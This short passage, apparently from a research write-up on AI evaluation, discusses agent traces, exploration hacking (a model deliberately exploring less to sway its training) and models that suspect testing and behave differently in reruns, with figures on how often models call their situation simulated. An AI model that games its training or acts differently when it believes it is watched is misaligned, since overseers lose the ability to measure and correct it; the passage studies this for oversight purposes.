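Traces are still useful for suggesting what to test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without them. But a stated wish to explore is weak evidence that an agent's choices will gather much information. The models that Akke and colleagues studied acted on that wish, yet their choices clustered around candidates already in the context. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), a model may also deliberately explore less to influence the result of its training.

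A model that suspects it is being tested can behave differently in the reruns than it would on a real system. In the wider set of simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. An overseer should check the traces for such statements and make the copy more realistic if they are common. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. OpenAI found that models sometimes say this during real work too, in 0.76% of its internal traffic.
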